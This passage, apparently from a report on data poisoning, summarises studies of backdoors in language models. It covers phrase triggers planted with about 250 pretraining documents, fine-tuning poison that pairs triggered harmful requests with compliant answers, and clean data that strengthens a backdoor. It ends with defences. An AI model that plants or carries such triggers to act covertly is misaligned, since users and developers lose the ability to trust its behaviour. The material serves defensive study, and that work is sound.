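In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the largest study of pretraining poisoning up to then. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added to the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase.

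Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. These documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor using poisoned documents rather than poisoned labels. The attacker wrote both the trigger and the text that followed it, and nobody had labelled the documents, so a second annotator would have had nothing to correct. Against this kind of attack, developers have to rely on controlling where text comes from, filtering it and testing the finished model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

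The study's fine-tuning experiments are closer to label poisoning because they paired harmful requests containing a trigger with answers that complied. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. An owner should therefore record the poisoning budget as both a count and a percentage. Rando and Tramèr's 5% figure came from a single data set, so it does not show whether an attacker would need more flips to poison a larger one.

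### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can make poisoning more effective. In one of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. A second model trained on those lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

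They found the same effect with false labels on handwritten digits. They put a small white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The trained network classified 9.8% of new, patched pictures of those four digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set raised this to 60.5%. The patch already worked on the digits 0 to 4, so the clean data spread the backdoor to digits the attacker had never mislabelled.

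Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the poison cannot tell whether the unusual behaviour goes with the task or with the trigger. Clean examples of the same task show that it goes with the trigger. In their simple regression model, the share of the behaviour that the trigger produces is

$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matched clean examples are added.

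Unrelated clean data had little or no such effect. The German answers disappeared when general instructions replaced the clean number lists. The experiments mostly used two small language models, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models.

Screening a new batch of data on its own can miss an attack that works only in combination with data the owner already has. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned. An owner can instead train a test model on the new and existing data together.

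Developers can also remove features that identify an example's source, such as names or templates, before mixing data from different sources. Clarke and colleagues propose this but have not tested it as a general defence. When they removed the names from their number lists, the German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried.
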